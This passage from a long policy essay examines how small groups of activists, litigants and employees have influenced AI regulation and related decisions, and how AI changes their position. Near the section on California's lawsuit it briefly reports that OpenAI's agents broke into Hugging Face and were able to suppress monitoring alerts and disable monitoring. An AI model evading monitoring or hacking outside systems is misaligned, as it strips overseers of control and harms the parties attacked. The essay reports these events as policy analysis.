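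Delay suited many of the companies whose employees sat on the committee, but that does not show that they caused it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested in 2024 that some companies might be deliberately slowing down standards bodies, but a suspicion in one interview does not prove intent. Standards often run late, and these were unusually hard to write. Whatever its cause, the delay has the same effect on someone whom a hiring program rejects in the meantime.

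### Campaign money and a leaked bill

Culpepper found that managers owed little of their influence over takeover rules to campaign donations. AI companies and their investors have nonetheless spent heavily on American elections, which suggests that they no longer expect the subject to escape public attention. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any rules on general-purpose AI. Such a threat can influence officials before the firm spends any money, much as Key's latent opinion does, except that officials are anticipating the reaction of a donor rather than of voters.

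In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a fund for the 2026 midterm elections that started with more than $100 million and favoured light regulation. On the other side, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

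In Grossman and Helpman's model, opposing lobbies partly cancel each other out, so voters who want safeguards should be better off with the second fund than without it. But the second fund began with much less money than the first, and a large part of that money came from a company that would have to obey the rules. People who favour safeguards have no vote on how such a fund spends its money or which safeguards it asks for.

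Anthropic's own proposals show why that matters. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already under discussion, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would have let unlicensed evaluators assess models and required the government to convince a court that a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe before blocking it. It would also have overridden some state laws, a provision that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

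Companies often write draft bills, and legislators with small staffs often welcome them. By Carpenter and Moss's standard this was not capture, since the draft had changed no policy, and a company that wants some regulation may still sincerely prefer a milder version. It was still agenda-setting, on the kind of detail few voters would notice. A requirement to prove imminent catastrophe in court, though it sounds like a safeguard, could leave the government unable to act on a serious danger a year away.

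The episode also supports Culpepper's view of publicity. While the draft was confidential, only the people Anthropic had shown it to could object. Once it was public, the company promised a change within days, under pressure from advocates who already followed AI bills. There was no sign that the wider electorate had noticed. Without the leak, those advocates might first have seen the wording in a bill that already had sponsors.

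## What small groups of watchers have achieved

The advocates who objected to Anthropic's leaked bill got the company to promise new wording for one provision. Small groups have won larger victories elsewhere, including two rulings from the European Union's highest court, conditions on OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary company, and state laws on advanced AI. Several of these victories were later weakened.

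### Max Schrems and European data protection

In 2011, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, began complaining about Facebook to the data protection regulator in Ireland, where the company has its European headquarters. At the time, Facebook let users vote on changes to its privacy policy if enough of them commented, and in 2012 Schrems's campaign collected enough comments to force a vote. About 87% of those who took part opposed the changes. But Facebook had promised to obey the result only if 30% of its users voted, about 270 million people, and only 342,632 did. A second vote that December also fell short of the 30% threshold, and Facebook then abolished voting.

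A single complainant is enough to bring a case to court. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, revealed how much data the US government could obtain from technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States without adequate protection. The regulator refused to investigate, so he sued. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the agreement under which more than 4,000 companies moved Europeans' data across the Atlantic. The European Commission replaced it with Privacy Shield nine months later, but in July 2020 the court struck that down too, in a case that also grew out of Schrems's complaint. A third agreement followed in July 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected a French legislator's challenge to it in September 2025.

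Schrems had meanwhile co-founded noyb (short for "none of your business"), a Vienna charity with about two dozen staff and some 5,000 paying members. European law lets such groups complain on other people's behalf. On 25 May 2018, the day the General Data Protection Regulation took effect, noyb complained that Google and three Facebook services were forcing users to consent to the use of their data. France's regulator fined Google €50 million within eight months. Ireland's regulator took until January 2023 to fine Facebook's owner, Meta, €390 million. Its draft decision had accepted Meta's main legal argument, and it imposed the fine only after other European regulators overruled that draft. Meta changed its legal justification and later that year began charging Europeans who refused personalised advertising, and noyb filed a complaint about the charge.

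The pattern was similar when noyb turned to AI. In June 2024 it filed complaints in eleven countries about Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' posts. Meta paused the plan within days, at the Irish regulator's request, and went ahead about eleven months later, in May 2025, after a German court refused to stop it.

noyb calculated from official figures that European regulators imposed a fine in only about 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023. Many complaints are trivial and deserve no fine, but the figure suggests that getting a right enforced is much harder than getting a court to recognise it. Most Europeans took no part in these disputes. They can't vote Schrems out, but he can win only by persuading judges and regulators to apply a law that elected legislators passed.

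### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later raised money through a company that the charity controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan under which the charity would give up control and hold shares instead. Members of the public generally cannot sue over how a charity uses its assets, but state attorneys general can. Two had authority in this case, Delaware's because OpenAI had registered there and California's because it operates there.

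More than 60 Californian charities, foundations and labour groups formed a coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, which asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. In April 2025, about thirty people, including former OpenAI employees and law professors, published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, urging both attorneys general to stop the plan. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was also suing. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. The company said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general's offices.

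Both attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring of OpenAI in October 2025, with conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not be a director of the company. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making certain major changes.

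The coalition wanted a charity independent of the company and didn't get one. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely overseeing themselves. OpenAI also removed the cap on investors' returns, under which profits above a certain level would have gone to the charity.

The wider public played almost no part in this, but it is hard to say how much of it the coalition caused. The attorneys general had a legal duty to review the plan regardless of the letters, and Musk's lawsuit was expensive and embarrassing for OpenAI. Still, OpenAI credited civic leaders when it had no obvious need to, and the letters gave two busy offices a worked-out legal argument.

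### Ninety-nine votes to one, and then again

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill of about a thousand pages, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. Burying a provision in a huge bill is a tactic Arnold describes, and here it hid the ban from a legislator as well as from voters.

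The people who noticed were mostly other officials. Forty state attorneys general had already written to Congress against the ban, and 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors followed. Child-safety groups and musicians' organisations joined them. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which has a law against AI imitations of singers' voices, agreed to a compromise but abandoned it about a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

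That margin exaggerates the opposition because Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. The budget bill passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie. Losing one more Republican vote over the AI clause would have defeated the bill, so a few senators had far more power over the clause than they would have had over a separate bill.

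About five months after that victory, supporters of overriding state AI laws made their next serious attempt, trying to put an override in the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December 2025. Days later, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters still needed Congress.

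In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Unions and consumer advocates also objected, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. That September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators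 were working on a different draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

In 2025, supporters of a federal override of state rules offered the states' defenders almost nothing in return. By late 2026 they were offering audits and a power to block releases. Some people who care about safety might reasonably accept that trade, because one federal power to stop a dangerous model could be worth more than several state reporting rules.

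Opponents of an override have to defeat every attempt, though, because one success is enough to override the state laws. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of succeeding, the laws would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving five attempts. Campaigners who are tired, short of money or busy with another bill could lose the state laws in a single week in December.

### What the state laws lost on the way

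In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy opposition from technology companies and some prominent Democrats, then appointed a panel of experts to advise on a replacement. He signed a weaker bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

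Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and one of them, Encode, had three full-time employees. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, was in a position to try again and patient enough to do so. The new law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. That summer the bill also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

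New York's RAISE Act was weakened more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After companies lobbied Governor Hochul for months, she and the legislature agreed on a version without the ban and with maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. Most of its other requirements came to resemble California's, though New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and added a state office to oversee developers.

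Both governors could veto the bills, so companies that had failed to stop them in the legislature could still try to persuade the governor. Few voters followed any of this. Polls showed majorities in favour of such laws, which may have made an outright veto in New York look risky, but a governor cannot learn from polls how large a fine voters want.

Even the laws' sponsors regard them as insufficient. Illinois later passed a similar law, and in September 2026 the lead legislators behind the three states' laws, which are among the strongest AI laws in the country, published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the leading AI companies to agree voluntarily on a way to pace development that outsiders could verify, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

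### Many people roused by a building nearby

Opposition to data centres is the clearest case of many people acting on an issue related to AI. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports 833 opposition groups in 49 states by June 2026. These groups are small, but unlike the groups behind SB 53, they can fill a council chamber with neighbours.

Several organisations count the projects that such opposition has affected. Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, published its first-quarter figures in its *Q1 2026* report. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) report a narrower count by the climate company Relae. Heatmap's *Data Center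 Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of officials, regulatory filings and local media.

| Count | Months of 2026 | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | At least 75 blocked or delayed | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | 16 stopped | $64 billion |
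| Heatmap | July–September | Cancelled after sustained opposition | About $130 billion |

Relae's and Heatmap's totals for the same three months differ by a factor of two, so any single figure is weak evidence. Heatmap thinks its own total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose what they will cost. A delay also affects a town very differently from a cancellation. A developer who withdraws after protests may have run short of money or electricity, and may build the same data centre in the next county.

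Relae's count makes it easier to tell how projects were stopped. Local governments formally refused seven of its 16 projects and stopped another four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Relae had counted only seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025.

Opponents of data centres also won votes. On 3 November 2026, data centres featured in 41 local ballot measures across ten states, and voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures, and a poll there in October found 71% in favour of a temporary ban on new construction. In Texas, where Democrats won the races for governor and senator, candidates had campaigned prominently on data centres (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The senator-elect, James Talarico,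 wanted to end a state tax exemption projected to cost $3.3 billion.

Some officials now restrict data centres before anyone protests. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes state and local governments doing so before any developer has proposed one, and New York's governor launched a statewide moratorium on the largest kind. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. Rowe (2026) reported in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* that, three days after the midterm elections, the White House called off a technology panel that was to include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. That looks very much like officials responding to a public they had underestimated.

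Data centres fit Arnold's conditions almost perfectly because the harm is local and a council's vote is easy to trace. The anger is mostly about utility costs and pollution, according to Mahoney (2026) in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Refusing a permit gives a council no say in how a company tests its models. Bousquin (2026) found in *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* that large technology companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects in October. Heatmap puts their expected spending on data centres and AI at more than $800 billion this year.

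Every AI developer needs computing power, and an organised local group now has a real chance of blocking some of it. Heatmap's figures suggest that about half of the data centre projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. No campaign over AI model testing has a comparable record.

### Employees who resign and employees who sign

Employees of AI companies usually can't stop a release, even when they know a lot about it. They can resign publicly, as two researchers did in the same week of February 2026, but they then lose access to whatever the company does next. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises. He gave few details about the company's conduct, so outsiders had little to investigate. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and explained in the *New York Times* that she objected to its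 plans for advertising in ChatGPT because people had told the chatbot private things. Her complaint was specific, but OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements.

Employees have more often acted together. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, signed a letter asking for the right to criticise their employers. According to The Hill, they wrote that without effective government oversight of these companies, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

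A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July 2026. It said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition stopped any one of them from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Fortune (2026) and *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) both made clear, the letter requested the means to slow down later if necessary, though reports often describe it as a demand for a slowdown.

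The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day and 1,324 by early August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. By Lupia and McCubbins's reasoning, a signature that an employer approves of is weaker evidence than one that could get the signer fired. Even so, a copy of the first day's list, posted online by the user akrolsmir (2026), shows that 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. By Stigler's reasoning, an established company may also like an international limit because it binds competitors.

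The signers' request was followed mostly by more talk. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The state legislators' appeal for a pacing agreement came five weeks later. But President Trump opposed a slowdown by the leading companies, a position that Ossowski (2026) celebrated in *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race*, a column for the conservative site Townhall. The federal government was free to refuse the signers' request, and the signers had no court to turn to and no veto to use.

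The letter may have made it harder to dismiss a pause as something that will never happen, as Senator Blumenthal could in 2023. The people who would have to slow down have since asked for a way to do it.

### California sues

On 16 November 2026, a little over a year after he let OpenAI restructure, Bonta sued the company. His office had begun investigating after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an attack he called "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. It treats this as a public nuisance, a legal category states have also used against polluters and opioid companies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that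 Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits from the practices he objects to.

OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. Both points have some merit. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If frank reports become evidence in a lawsuit, other companies may write less frank ones unless the law requires them to be candid.

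No small group could have brought this case. An attorney general can demand documents and has a permanent staff of lawyers. Californians elect their attorney general, so they can replace him if he sues too often or too rarely. But he acted after the attack, and even a successful case could take years. The court had not ruled on anything by early December.

### Subpoenas and a handful of donors

Effective watchers also become targets. In the second half of 2025, as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, at home during dinner. In it, OpenAI demanded Encode's private messages about SB 53, among other things. OpenAI also asked the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group, to list the journalists, congressional offices and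 former employees it had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and Kwon thought this made it reasonable to ask who was backing the group. He also called subpoenas a normal part of litigation.

OpenAI's question about Musk's money was fair, since he had funded at least one of the seven groups, the Future of Life Institute, years earlier. Encode and the Midas Project denied taking any. But OpenAI also asked for messages about a state safety bill, and it is much harder to see why it needed those to answer the question. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great". The Midas Project's founder said insurers then refused to cover the group.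 A group of three people may spend weeks answering a demand that a company with hundreds of lawyers can send in an afternoon.

Dependence on a few donors is a less visible weakness. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds many of the same kinds of group. These investments do not show that either man has told anyone to soften criticism of Anthropic, and groups with such funding have criticised the company. But a group that gets most of its budget from one donor may avoid criticism it expects him to dislike, even if he never asks it to.

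Money from a few people can also disappear. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed roughly $160 million to AI safety and other causes when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its staff resigned within days, and some groups lost grants they had already planned to spend. noyb is less vulnerable because thousands of members each pay a little, so no single member can close it by leaving.

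### The power they borrowed

Commitment does not explain which of these groups won. Schrems was as determined in 2012, when he failed to get the 270 million voters he needed, as in 2015, when he had to persuade only a majority of judges and won. Some of the same people campaigned for SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but no major company paused. EyesOnOpenAI had about 60 organisations, and it could appeal to two attorneys general with the power to block the deal.

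In each success, the watchers reached somebody with the power to decide: a court, an attorney general, a few senators whose votes the leadership needed, or a town council afraid of its voters. This is partly true by definition, since only people with that power can change a decision. How often they respond is a more useful question, but famous cases are a poor guide to the answer.

Suppose 100 small groups each contest one decision, and five win. Journalists write about four of the five winners but only five of the 95 losers. Somebody who reads all nine stories will think that small groups win 44% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. The 100 cases also exclude decisions that no group noticed.

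The record also leaves out some of the watchers' most valuable successes, which biases it in the other direction. A company that drops a plan because its lawyers expect a complaint from noyb does not announce it. Only the figures for European regulators and American data centres include even a rough count of failures, and they show very different success rates. The regulators impose fines in about one case in a hundred, while about half of contested data centre projects are cancelled.

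A fairer test would start with decisions whose outcomes nobody yet knows. American state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025. A researcher could randomly sample such bills as they are introduced, record who supports and opposes each one and which officials those people can reach, and later see what happened to each bill.

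## How AI changes the position of the few who watch

The small groups that have won so far did so by reaching someone with the power to decide. AI is changing how much such officials need the public, whether they can tell who is writing to them, how much work it takes to watch them, and how long anyone has to object. AI helps an engaged minority by reducing the work of reading documents. Automating jobs would probably hurt that minority, and it is also hurt as AI models become harder to monitor. The harm from faked letters and fast AI releases depends largely on the law.

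### If governments need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because economies and governments cannot run without human work. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. If AI did most of that work, a government could fund itself mainly by taxing AI profits and would have little reason to care whether its citizens were represented. Replacing soldiers and police officers with AI would also remove people who can refuse an order to ignore an election result.

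This could happen without anyone plotting against the public. Each company or agency would only have to choose the machine that did a job better or more cheaply, and those that refused would fall behind. Citizens might try to protect their place in the economy through politics, but the companies gaining from automation would have more and more money to influence politics. Even a public that followed all this closely might have little bargaining power left.

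The part of the argument about taxes can be put into numbers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46% of output when capital takes 40% of income, and under 10% when capital takes 90%.

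No country has automated that much of its economy, so the closest evidence comes from governments funded by oil. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. Ross found some evidence for three explanations: oil money lets a government tax lightly and buy support, it pays for security forces, and it enriches a country without moving people into the industrial and service jobs that make them harder to control.

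Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011). Because oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for reasons that predated the oil, Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. Countries that came to rely more on oil or minerals did not generally become less democratic, and if anything became slightly more democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in "The Big Oil Change" (2014) that the period matters. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of that profit, and after that, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

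If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes when the government itself collects the money. This is a problem for Irwin and colleagues, who propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the units of text that AI models process, partly to prevent citizens from losing power. The tax would replace lost revenue, but it would also let the government do without its citizens' work, much as oil revenue does. Irwin and colleagues answer that legislatures should pass the tax early, while governments still have a reason to look after people.

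The comparison with oil holds only partly. Most of this research concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so the studies give less reason to expect that countries with working elections will lose them. But AI may do the jobs of teachers and accountants, which oil does not, so its effect could be larger. Irwin and colleagues also misstate the warning slightly when they write that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. These are fairly rich countries, and their governments spend heavily on citizens who cannot vote them out. Kulveit and colleagues describe something similar as "relative disempowerment", in which people stay prosperous while losing influence.

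Pensioners are a good argument against the whole theory of Kulveit and colleagues. They do little paid work and cannot strike, but in 1989 their anger was enough to make Congress repeal most of its new Medicare law. Votes seem to be enough as long as elections work. A defender of the theory could reply that elections work partly because millions of officials, soldiers and workers would resist if someone cancelled them, and that pensioners benefit from this resistance without contributing much to it. Nobody can settle the question with today's evidence.

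Some members of the engaged minority would lose influence well before the state did. The Writers Guild won its limits on AI because studios needed writers, and AI companies listen to open letters from their engineers partly because the engineers are hard to replace. Schrems, by contrast, challenged Facebook through the courts and never had labour to withhold from it. Groups that work through courts should keep their influence longer than groups that depend on strikes or resignations.

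### Letters from people who did not write them

A letter to an agency used to be modest evidence that somebody cared enough to write it. By Lupia and McCubbins's reasoning, that effort made the letter more believable. Software that produces thousands of letters in an afternoon removes that evidence for real letters as well as fake ones. If an agency receives 50 real letters and 5,000 fake ones, an official who reads 100 at random will see about one real letter on average.

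People were faking public comments by the millions before chatbots existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments about repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. State investigators found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million against it, or about 50 cents each.

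The industry's contractors were supposed to find people who agreed to sign. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes one that claimed to have signed up 1.5 million people through advertisements. It had actually copied about 1.4 million names and contact details from records stolen in a data breach. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. In 2021, more than three years after the commission repealed the rules, three other contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million.

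#### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The best-known recent case comes from the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules to reduce sales of gas heaters. The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules and rejected them 7 to 5.

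In an investigation republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the *Los Angeles Times* used public records requests to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, and he would not say who paid for the campaign.

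According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the agency's staff had noticed that one email thanked the executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written, and that several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent a message and three knew nothing about one. Even if those five were typical, the share of supposed senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the agency reasonably declined to draw a conclusion.

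It is unclear whether AI wrote any of these emails. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura that the company offers AI tools but did not use them in this campaign. He credits outreach to more than half a million people in its database. It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but this was in a sponsored article about the campaign. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue the board. The board sent the proposals back to a committee, and by March 2026 the agency was considering a secure portal for comments.

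#### Smaller numbers can be enough

Regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area received letters opposing a similar rule, but ten of the people named as senders told the *San Francisco Chronicle* they had never sent one. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 such letters for the Bay Area Council, a business group. Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Colombia's entire consultation on AI drew 73 submissions, so 85 false letters would have outnumbered them.

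Some officials find the fakes by writing back. Takemura recounts that when two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails that CiviClick had also helped produce in support of a gas pipeline, the constituents had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. Checking thousands of letters this way is much harder. In an earlier dispute over drilling for gas in Ohio's state parks, a dozen volunteers called more than 800 people whose names were on letters and reached only 107, according to Ohio Capital Journal (2024). The volunteers had already asked the commission's chair to take the letters off its website, and she had told them to contact the attorney general instead.

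Finding fakes may not change the decision, either. *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that an executive at the company proposing the solar farm read the public comments and found at least 34 apparently false names or addresses. *Ohio Blocks Big Solar Farm, Despite Apparently Fake Public Comments*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, says that regulators acknowledged the suspicious comments but still refused the permit, citing opposition from local governments. That may have been a good reason, but nobody was punished for the fakes during the permit process, and people planning the next campaign will have noticed.

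#### Defences that also keep out real people

Agencies can make letters harder to send. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals from people refused environmental records, stopped taking appeals by email in April 2026 after receiving long, error-filled submissions written with AI. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes internal messages in which staff worried about people who aren't "tech savvy". These appeals came from real people, who each had to pay a €50 fee. A fee deters mass faking well, but it also deters people with little money and would hardly affect a company.

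California's SB 1159, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, states that AI systems do not count as persons or members of the public under the state's open-government laws. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), also forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. If CiviClick's denial is true, that ban would not have covered the South Coast emails, even if many of them were false. Another new law, AB 1736, applies whether or not AI is used. According to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026), it bars organisations that employ lobbyists from faking public support or using people's names without permission. But its ban on using names without permission covers messages to state officials, and the South Coast district is a regional body.

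SB 1159 lets agencies check for AI with the detection tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide. Those tools cover images, audio and video, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1159* (2026). They would therefore be little help with an email.

The law could also get in the way of watchdogs who rely on records requests, which is how the South Coast campaign was exposed. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, objected that the law might deter journalists and researchers who use AI to send requests to many agencies at once. Legislators then added an exemption for people who use AI for their own dealings with government, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Asking 400 cities for their contracts with AI companies,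 as a reporter might, is not ordinary participation, and the exemption does not mention charities.

A ban on impersonation by any means, with someone responsible for checking a sample of letters, would protect small groups better than a rule about AI. It would also still allow people to use a chatbot to write letters that express their own views.

### Reading at a price small groups can afford

Occupy the SEC needed trained people and months of meetings to get through one proposed rule. One person would need more than six months of full-time work to read the 13,698 comments on AI policy that Tran and colleagues collected, at five minutes per comment. Tran and colleagues instead had a language model extract the sources from the longer comments. A small charity could now afford something similar, and the cost drops as AI prices fall.

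Watchdogs were already using such tools before the latest models. In 2018 Transparency International's branch in Ukraine added AI to Dozorro, its project for monitoring public contracts, to pick out suspicious tenders for people to examine. CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California, runs a database called Digital Democracy that uses AI to transcribe legislative hearings and links the hearings to votes and donations. In 2024 its reporters used the database to show how often Democratic legislators killed bills by not voting, which avoids a recorded "no". This is one of the ways of hiding responsibility that Arnold described, and it had been hard to document across thousands of bills.

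Outsiders can also study how officials use AI. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looks for signs of AI-written text in documents that governments publish. Detectors make many mistakes, especially when someone has paraphrased or translated the text, and they can wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others. They are more useful for estimating the share of AI text across thousands of documents than for deciding whether to throw away one person's letter, because researchers can adjust an estimate for known errors.

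Cheap AI lowers the cost of watching, which is C in Downs's calculation, and also makes it easier to take part. The California committee's analysis describes Objector, a British service that scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objecting and writes the letters. A couple in Kent built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a single application. Its users are real people with real objections, but somebody still has to consider each letter, and experts have warned that the service could bring the planning system to a halt. American agencies are experimenting with AI in writing rules, and former officials warn that courts may overturn those rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

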